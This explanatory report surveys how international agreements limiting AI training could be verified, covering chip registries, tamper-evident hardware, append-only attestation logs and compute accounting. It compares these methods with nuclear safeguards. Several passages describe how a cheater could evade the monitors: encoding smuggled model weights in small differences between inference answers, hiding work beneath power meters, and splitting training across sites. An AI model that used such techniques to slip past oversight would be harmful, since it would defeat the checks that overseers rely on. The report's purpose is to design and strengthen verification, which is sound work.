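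The rest of the paper's figures are estimates. For a data center with 100,000 chips, the owner would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the true cost should be lower.

Hashes can also reveal private data if each covers too little text. AI models write with a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens with each hash, or hashing many packets together.

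Their device is meant to stop a company from sending out the results of secret work, on the theory that a hidden training run is of little use if the model can't leave the data center. It therefore also removes places in the traffic where someone could hide a message. The largest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models give to customers. If the verifier's reruns tolerate small differences, a cheater could encode data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data center with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cheater controls every answer and that the chips are always busy. Exact reruns would close most of the gap, which is why the dispute over them matters.

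The device monitors only the cables, so guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radios and other connections. The device also would not detect secret work whose useful result is very short, such as a yes-or-no answer.

### Does tampering have to be impossible?

A verifier does not need unbreakable hardware if it can tell afterward that someone broke it. Shavit argued that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways an inspector could find, particularly if its packaging shows when someone has opened it. A company that alters thousands of chips for a secret training run can't predict which ones the verifier will pick for inspection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls detecting tampering the appropriate standard and compares it to IAEA safeguards, in which a seal on a plutonium store shows that someone has opened it but doesn't stop them from doing so.

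Evidence of tampering deters only a cheater that wants to stay hidden. A government that abandons an agreement can remove the monitors and keep using the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore distinguishes between checking past use, for which evidence of tampering is enough, and guaranteeing future use, which would require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in.

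Cankaya doubts that seals and similar measures can give full assurance against a capable state, now or perhaps ever, and proposes adding cameras, sensors and possibly guards. That caution seems right for an agreement between the United States and China, since either country could practice on identical equipment until it found an attack that left no trace. A reseller in Malaysia is a much weaker opponent, and seals and random inspections might be enough for most buyers of that kind.

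### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The main alternative to distant monitors is to seal a monitor in with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, both chips would erase their secret keys, and neither could sign a statement again.

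The guarantee processors in a data center could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or any details of the model. The design would be public, so both sides could check it for back doors. Owners or governments could also program the processors to enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reaches a limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require approval from several states. Buyers who fear a kill switch would probably still object, but a version that only reports would not need one.

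Baker and colleagues put flexHEG in the same category as network taps. Its guarantee processor could sit on the AI chip or next to it. Building the processor into the chip gives the best security and access to data but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to their designs. The new chips would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, that process would finish between the fall of 2030 and late 2034. Adding a separate device to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network, would be faster, but an attacker might find the device easier to disconnect.

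Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build many data centers before 2030. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but warned that early versions might have to be less secure and check simpler rules.

### What works today

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods in April 2026. Governments could already use physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use. Ansari put Shavit's scheme, counters built into chips and flexHEG in a lower category, for technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. Agreements between rival states would depend most on these less mature methods.

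Software can already distinguish AI training from other work by the pattern of power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. So although a cloud company could use it now to check honest customers, a verifier could not rely on it to catch a cheater.

Engineers have also demonstrated parts of this verification on a small scale. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that produces a limited signed certificate of which code and data went into a model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing of AI models on secure hardware with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. These projects show that two parties can check something about a model without exchanging their secrets, but both involved willing partners.

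None of these papers reports a convincing trial, which would follow a training run on thousands of chips from the first hash to the final answer while a skilled team tried to cheat. This may be partly because so little money has been spent. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and funders expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Together, those sums are less than a tenth of the IAEA's annual safeguards budget.

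## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for compute, and where does it break?

Comparing research grants for chip verification with the IAEA's budget makes sense only if checking chips involves similar work to checking uranium. In some ways, checking chips should be easier.

### Where chips are easier to check

Inspectors can count chips one by one and identify each by its serial number. If a register lists 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,998, the inspector can tell which two are missing. At a uranium fuel factory, even an honest operator's books can be off by hundreds of kilograms, and nobody can tell which kilograms are missing.

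Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Uranium, by contrast, comes from mines in many countries. No workshop can build an H100, but Kemp found that ordinary workshops could build basic centrifuges.

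*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could check a chip factory. Instruments on the machines would count output, auditors would look for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments. American and Soviet inspectors similarly monitored the gates of a few of each other's missile factories. Ansari notes that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, so this advantage could shrink.

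### Where nuclear material is easier to check

Enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find long afterward, even in a renovated building. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. A data center uses power and gives off heat while it trains a model, but the chips look the same afterward. An inspector who arrives a month late has to rely on whatever records exist. Chips also give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up.

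Renting makes chips harder to check too. A country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium has to bring the uranium home, where it enters the country's accounts. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can receive the finished model over the internet. Inspectors counting chips would find none missing in Malaysia and no new ones in China. To detect the rental, they would need the cloud company's customer records or a way to check what the chips were used for. Customers can also move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

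The most serious difference is that people can copy trained models. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so balancing receipts against shipments would not reveal the theft. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Even a government that had honestly deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

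Nuclear knowledge also spreads by copying. A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from URENCO, but Pakistan still had to build the machines and enrich the uranium, whereas someone with a copied model needs only a few chips to run it. Barnett concludes that governments would have to prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling their use afterward would be far harder. Chip verification is therefore most valuable before a training run is finished.

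Private ownership is a smaller difference between chips and nuclear material than it seems. Companies own most AI chips and guard their methods, but companies also own many nuclear plants, and inspectors have worked near secret centrifuge designs for decades. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Nuclear material is still easier to check in this respect, because governments already collect records of it from the companies that hold it, and no agency does the same for exported chips.

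### A significant quantity of compute

IAEA inspectors use 8 kg of plutonium as the threshold for a loss that matters. The equivalent for compute would be the amount needed to train a dangerous model, but nobody has agreed on that amount. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training runs above a stated size, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By comparison, when Cochran and Paine challenged the IAEA's plutonium figure, they disagreed with the agency by a factor of about eight.

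Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so:

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

Compute is work done over time, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium. A site with 32,000 H100s would use roughly 32 megawatts (MW), but an operator with only 10,000 could do the same training by running them for about 290 days. The same chips can also do permitted work for most of the year and forbidden work for the rest, so inspectors have to track both how many there are and how long they run.

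Developers also need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability as they find better algorithms and training data. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows how many H100s developers would need for 90 days to match what 32,000 can do today.

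| Time from now | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,000 | 3,200 | 640 |
| 2 years | 8,000 | 320 | 13 |
| 3 years | 4,000 | 32 | Less than 1 |

At Ho's central rate, the number would fall below 10,000 in about six months. In about 20 months, it would fall below 758, the number of H100s needed to exceed the American limit on remote access for Chinese companies.

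These rates are very uncertain, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers infer them from released models, often without knowing how much compute the developers used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests sixtyfold. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found that sources still differed by an order of magnitude.

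Some of the improvement may also be out of reach for a small secret project, but this offers little reassurance about a hidden site with 1,000 H100s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that better methods save much less compute in small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have cut the compute needed only about twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. One H100 performs 10¹⁶ useful operations in 25 seconds, so a site with 1,000 of them could carry out much larger training runs.

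The plutonium figure does not decline in this way, because physics sets a minimum for a bomb. The IAEA has used the same figure since the 1970s. A hidden store of plutonium would make about as many bombs in 2029 as in 2026. But if training efficiency improves tenfold each year, 1,000 H100s hidden today could by late 2029 train a model that would now take a million of them.

The effect of better training methods on a compute limit depends on the limit's purpose. If Washington wants to stay ahead of China, it can raise the limit as the best models improve, because matching an old model gives China little advantage. If governments want to prevent anyone from training a model that could help design a pathogen, they have to lower the limit with every improvement in training methods, and eventually they would have to monitor very small clusters. Counting chips in large data centers will therefore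 serve the first purpose for much longer than the second.

The time inspectors have to respond might also shrink each year. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a country needs to turn nuclear material into bomb parts, which changes little. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the country that is behind secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the other's level. Two years into the pause, it needs less than six because it has many more chips. In Gan's example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. Gan assumed most of the inputs, so the exact dates mean little, but the time to respond would probably shrink in any pause that let chip stocks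 grow.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three problems: making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, making sure that new chips go into monitored buildings, and finding hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centers that no declaration or record covers. They ask how well governments could solve each problem as the compute needed for a violation falls.

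Checks on monitored and new chips are expected to hold up fairly well. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip individually and, as a last resort, have the building's electricity cut off. Governments can track new chips from the handful of factories that make them, or stop production. Finding hidden computing capacity would become infeasible before these other checks do, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings.

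| Size | Power | What an observer sees from outside | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere in between |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

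Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW. This estimate rests on a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the study was trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult. The 32,000 chips in the example above fall within that range.

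Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of the total, so about 17 million chips have no confirmed site.

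Most of those 17 million chips are not hidden. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, whereas a government could ask the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be about 31 times the 32,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Accounting is notoriously weak at large reprocessing plants, where the standard measurement error is about ten significant quantities of plutonium. The world's chip accounts are for now even less precise, although chips are much easier to count than plutonium in a pipe.

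A register of all new chips would stop the stock of unregistered chips from growing, so governments would have to search thoroughly only once, when an agreement began. The longer they wait to set up the register, the more unregistered chips they will have to find.

They would probably depend on spies and informers for that search, as nuclear inspectors have. Baker counted four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it started looking. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after a war.

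### Which nuclear methods carry over?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She asks how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to set it up, and how soon they could. She discusses three in detail.

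Krawec rates open-source monitoring as highly feasible. The IAEA has a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, which analysts then check. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission, and Epoch's catalog of data centers already provides part of it. Krawec gives voluntary reports a medium rating. AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and could add incidents and safety test results, but only if they wanted to. Inventories of the hardware in each data center get a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

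These ratings measure how easily each tool could be adopted, and the tools that are easiest to adopt would mostly prove the least. Open-source monitoring can miss whatever an owner keeps quiet, and a voluntary report relies on the company's word, whereas an inspector can check a list of serial numbers against the actual chips. The low rating for inventories seems too pessimistic for exported chips, because a supplier's government can require a list as a condition of supply without any international body. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to do this.

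Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification layers, reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023. He examined how governments verify three kinds of nuclear agreements: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure. Baker argued that governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training to levels they had managed in nuclear arms control, on two conditions:

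- Researchers must develop ways to check hardware that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount.
- Governments must set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly when the political will appears.

The second condition comes from the history of the IAEA, whose safeguards began with small reactors and widened as governments got used to them. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI, which later called publicly for something like an IAEA for AI.

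Baker's first condition is still unmet, since nobody has shown that the methods for checking what a chip did can withstand a skilled cheater. American end-use checks and location software could be a start on the second, but they give no international body any powers. The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Baker acknowledges, very few governments are known to have tried to cheat the strongest systems.

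Baker limited his conclusion to training that needs thousands of specialized chips, a limit that matters more now than it did in 2023. Nuclear inspectors had decades to correct their mistakes while the significant quantity of plutonium stayed the same. By contrast, if Ho's central rate is right, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today will need only hundreds in two years. Baker's optimism seems justified for the largest training runs, but only briefly for any given level of capability.

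### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, takes the opposing view. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. A technology with so many uses is hard to put under one agency.

Krawec replies that such critics usually reject the IAEA as an organization without examining its tools. Several well-known objections do concern only the institution. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy says most countries value the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power plants, and doubts that AI needs an agency to spread its benefits. The political scientist Robert Trager knows of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology they considered vital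 to their security and could not replace. Helen Toner of CSET thought such discussions might be "ahead of their time" because the danger was still theoretical. Ansari adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and that the IAEA can't force a country to comply.

These objections concern whether governments would let anyone install a landmark server in Singapore or act on its measurements. Even if every objection is right, the server would still measure a chip's distance correctly.

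Other objections concern verification itself. Chip checks cannot find copied models, and better training methods make a dangerous project easier to hide. Horowitz's point about general use also creates a problem for inspectors, because no measurement of a chip indicates its purpose as well as enrichment indicates uranium's. Uranium enriched to 4 percent is reactor fuel, and at 90 percent it is suitable for a bomb. Rules for AI instead have to use an indirect sign of danger, such as the size of a training run, but a small run can produce a dangerous model and a large run a harmless one.

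Ansari considers Milton Mueller's position the strongest skeptical one in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If this works for larger models, someone could divide 32,000 chips among 32 sites of 1,000 each, and satellites would probably miss every site.

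But splitting the work doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. If a register had tracked those chips from the factory, 32,000 would still be missing from where they should be. Mueller's argument therefore weakens the case for searching for large buildings more than the case for counting new chips. It would be much stronger if developers could train dangerous models on the consumer chips in gaming computers, which no one plans to register.

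Barnett expects that governments may keep inspectors out of military data centers even if nothing forbidden happens there, and a rival could not tell whether a refusal was hiding a violation. The NPT avoided this problem by leaving the weapons programs of the five recognized nuclear powers uninspected. An AI agreement between the United States and China could not do the same, because they are the two countries that would most need to check each other.

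For that relationship, the American and Soviet missile treaties are a closer precedent than the IAEA. Under the later treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were, let inspectors count them, and relied on satellites and spies to find any the other had not declared. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference when both sides had thousands. A few thousand hidden chips might matter more, because the same chips could train a more capable model each year.

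## What would a cumulative attestation system look like?

Under New START, every American and Russian missile had a unique identifying number, and each government notified the other when a missile moved to a new base or was sent to be destroyed. By the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two had exchanged more than 25,000 notices, which inspectors could compare with what they saw on site. Nobody keeps a record like this for AI chips. "Cumulative attestation" is this reference's own term for such a record, and the design below combines parts that researchers have published separately. Signed statements about each chip would accumulate in a record that nobody could alter unnoticed, and each new check could draw on the earlier ones.

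Governments could start the record before sophisticated checks inside chips are ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expects those checks to take a few years, and says an incremental approach would begin with other techniques, such as cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations, updated at every sale, as highly feasible within a year.

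### The entries and who signs them

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each powerful chip when it is made, then logging its owners, transfers and declared uses. The table extends this to the chip's whole life, with suggested signers.

| Event | What the entry records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, chip type, public key | Chip designer and factory |
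| Sale | Seller, buyer, license, permitted uses | Seller and buyer |
| Installation | Building, rack, connected chips | Data center owner and the chip |
| Location check | Greatest possible distance from a landmark server | The chip and the landmark |
| Use | Hashes of the declared work, hours run, meter readings | Data center owner, and the verifier's tap or meter |
| Inspection | Chips examined, seals, findings | Inspector and a representative of the site |
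| Resale | New holder, new permitted uses | Old and new holders |
| Destruction | Serial number, method, remains | Owner and an independent witness |

Most entries need two signers whose interests differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. A distributor therefore wants its customer's signature as soon as the chips leave, and the customer has good reason not to sign for chips that never arrived. Two signatures don't help if the buyer and seller collude, but the chip also signs when the data center installs it. A replica server with a real label could not produce the chip's signature. A landmark server also signs each location check.

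The installation entry could also show which chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the data that chips exchange, which would help a verifier confirm how many of them form one cluster.

How a chip is used is the hardest thing to record. Ansari notes that an H100 already counts its own operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. A cheating owner might therefore be able to falsify the counts, so the table adds a tap or meter that the verifier controls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether hardware could ever provide evidence that rival governments would trust, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

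Inspectors would visit factories as well as data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends random visits to check that registered owners still control their chips, that data centers contain no unregistered clusters, and that factories make no unregistered chips. The witness at a chip's destruction matters because an owner who has sold a chip to a smuggler can most easily explain its absence by saying that it broke and was shredded. Similarly, the operator of a reprocessing plant could hide diverted plutonium by overstating the amount in the plant's waste.

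### How an append-only log works

Nobody should be able to rewrite the record unnoticed. The simplest protection is to put a hash of each entry into the next one. Suppose entry 1 records a sale, entry 2 contains the hash of entry 1, and entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2. If somebody changes the buyer's name in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 2. They could correct entry 2, but that would change its hash too, so they would have to redo every entry that follows. The latest hash would then be different, and anyone who had saved the old one would notice.

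Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate stating that the website's key belongs to the bank. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false one for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which issuers publish their certificates in append-only logs. Chrome has required this for new certificates since 2018. An issuer can still create a false certificate, but the website's real owner can find it in the log. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission.

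Certificate logs arrange their hashes in a tree, which makes checking faster. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to Washington and the other to Beijing. The two governments would discover this if they compared their latest hashes, each of which fits on one line. An owner might also try to drop an entry it wanted to hide before it reached the log. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises the possibility that network taps could sign a running hash of everything they have sent, which would make a missing entry detectable.

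The log can't prevent false entries, but if an owner records a chip as destroyed and the chip later turns up in Shenzhen, the owner can't withdraw the statement, and the log shows who else signed it.

### How secrets stay out of the log

Most entries would contain a hash of the details, and the owner would keep the details. Anyone could work out a short fact, such as a country's name, from its hash, so the owner would add a long random number to each fact before hashing it. When an inspector asked, the owner would show both the fact and the number.

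Even if rivals can't read any of the entries, the pattern of entries can still reveal a large purchase, such as when a company adds 10,000 chips in a week. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location and computing capacity can expose strategic information. Companies could submit a batch of fixed size every day, padded with blank entries, which would hide the timing with little extra effort.

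### The compute balance

The entries on use would feed an account modelled on the one that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium:

capacity × time = checked training + checked inference + verified idle time + unexplained remainder

Capacity is the number of useful operations per second that the site's registered chips can perform together. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. Training and inference count as checked if the verifier can rerun random samples of them successfully. Idle time counts as the operations the chips could have performed but didn't.

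Take a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its peak speed. A quarter of 90 days has about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The quarter's account might look like this:

| | Share | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked training (several permitted runs) | 60% | 129.6 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
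| Checked inference | 25% | 54.0 million | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Verified idle time | 10% | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained remainder | 5% | 10.8 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

If an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the unexplained remainder from one quarter is less than a sixth of a forbidden run, but if the site leaves the same amount unexplained every quarter, the total will pass 10²⁶ in about 19 months. A verifier who started each quarter from zero would never notice the total, so the account has to carry the remainder over. Japan's pilot reprocessing plant built up its 206 kg plutonium gap in the same way, over 26 years.

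The cause of the remainder determines how fast the total grows. If the remainder is random measurement error, as likely to be negative as positive, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total after eight quarters would be √8 × 1.6 × 10²⁵, or about 4.4 × 10²⁵. If the remainder is always positive, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶. A steady climb points to hidden work or to a measurement error that is always in the same direction, and recalibrating the meters would help tell which.

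A carried-over remainder can also shrink, because the owner keeps the data behind its old hashes and the verifier can go back and check more of last year's work, perhaps with better software. A cheater would then have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear inspectors can't go back and measure plutonium that left a plant years ago.

The account should also cover all of an owner's sites together. Ten sites like this one would leave a total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations unexplained every quarter, enough to pass the limit in about two months.

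### How small could the remainder be?

A 5 percent remainder is optimistic with today's methods. According to Baker and colleagues, there is no simple way to tell from outside how fast a chip is computing, since chips run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak. One approach they describe is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently.

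Suppose the verifier assumes that training reaches 40 percent of peak speed, but an honest owner's programs reach only 35 percent. The declared training then accounts for only seven-eighths of the 129.6 million hours it took. The other 16.2 million hours look unexplained, and they exceed the remainder in the table. If the verifier assumes 35 percent and the owner secretly reaches 40, the owner can hide the same number of hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving honest owners technical help to reach the assumed speed.

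Power meters alone can't rule out hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the precision and values of the numbers involved, and the chip's owner controls both. The owner could therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case, the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times what the chip can do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 1 because hidden work can use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. One schedule constructed in the paper hid at least 0.41 times the chip's full-speed output in the declared format.

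Under the strictest extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work at a known chip setting, the figure fell to 0.059 of peak speed. For the site in the example, that comes to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations a quarter, nearly three times the assumed remainder, and would pass the limit in six or seven months. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation assumes that everything favors the cheater at once. Even so, much of the reduction to a 5 percent remainder would have to come from network taps and reruns.

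The system would also have to check idle time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes filling a machine's memory with random data, then requesting random pieces of it at short notice. A machine that returns them fast enough has no room left for a secret model. Filling the working memory of a large group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. Nobody has yet shown that a timer on the network could be used to distinguish data stored in a machine's own memory from data stored in its neighbor's.

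### Could a cheater join the remainders together?

Adding up remainders makes sense only if a cheater could combine the hidden work into one model. This looks feasible within a single site, because developers regularly save a model's weights during training and can resume from them later. At a site with 100,000 chips, a remainder of 5 percent could therefore be 5,000 chips working in secret all the time, or all of them working in secret for 72 minutes a day.

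The hidden work can also be done in short pieces. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a model on one H200 using the capacity that inference left spare. Another test alternated training with inference in episodes as short as five seconds. But the model had only 168 million parameters. A large model spread across thousands of chips would take longer to load and would need all of them to be free at suitable times.

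Work at separate sites is harder to combine. Chips in a data center typically exchange training data over connections of 400 gigabits a second or more. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then average the changes across sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this with groups of 16 H100s on ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. After allowing for the efficiency lost by training across sites, 4,706 such groups, with hardware costing $3.8 billion, could within about two years do the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations at one site. Because each group has little memory, the model would be too small to make full use of that training. It would be only about as good as a better-sized model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

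The largest real training run that Rahman found using these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶, so the simulation goes far beyond what anyone has shown. But a cheater using leftover time at large data centers would have more memory at each site and probably faster connections than Rahman assumed. It seems safest to assume that a single owner's remainders could be combined, and to apply that assumption less strictly across unrelated companies.

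A slow run also risks becoming obsolete, since someone who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip efficiency + growth in training efficiency + growth in spending)

At growth rates like today's, the answer is about four and a half months, and hardly anyone would stretch a run beyond 19 months. Under an agreement that slowed all three growth rates, Rahman's answer is about 740 days. A patient cheater would therefore be most dangerous under the kind of agreement that most needs verification. Carrying remainders over for at least two years would cover that case.

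The limit might fall in the meantime. If governments lowered it tenfold a year to keep up with better training methods, the site's 5 percent remainder would exceed the limit after about six months.

### Counting the chips

The balance means little if some of the 100,000 chips have left the building. Under the formula nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium, checking about 230 randomly chosen chips gives a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip if 1,000 are gone. The same confidence takes about 2,280 checks if 100 are gone, and about 20,600 if 10 are.

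Repeated sampling makes inspectors more likely to detect missing chips. If 100 chips are missing, one round of 230 checks has a 21 percent chance of revealing it. After ten quarterly rounds, the chance is 90 percent, provided that the chips stay missing and inspectors draw a new random sample each time. But a replica that fooled inspectors once would probably fool them in every round.

Losing 1,000 chips would not be an emergency under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because the chips would need about eight years to perform that many. Inspectors therefore have time to let the samples accumulate, unless the limit falls quickly.

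### False alarms, and alarms that never sound

In the H200 experiment, Kimpson clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of idle time and declared inference, then flagged anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

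One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Software would have to discard any alarm not supported by a second instrument, such as a network tap, and rerun a random sample of the declared work behind the rest.

For findings that stay unclear, Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps:

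1. The verifier asks the owner for an explanation.
2. It inspects the suspicious site, chips or staff more intensively.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than usual, which might include letting inspectors read the owner's code.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that some or all of the owner's computers stop while it investigates.

They also suggest partial penalties, so that nobody can carry out a serious violation as a series of doubtful small ones. The log would help with the first two steps because it gives every site a history. If chips at most sites average three alarms a day and those at one site average six, inspectors know to start there. The two sides would also have to test the system together beforehand to learn which faults are normal.

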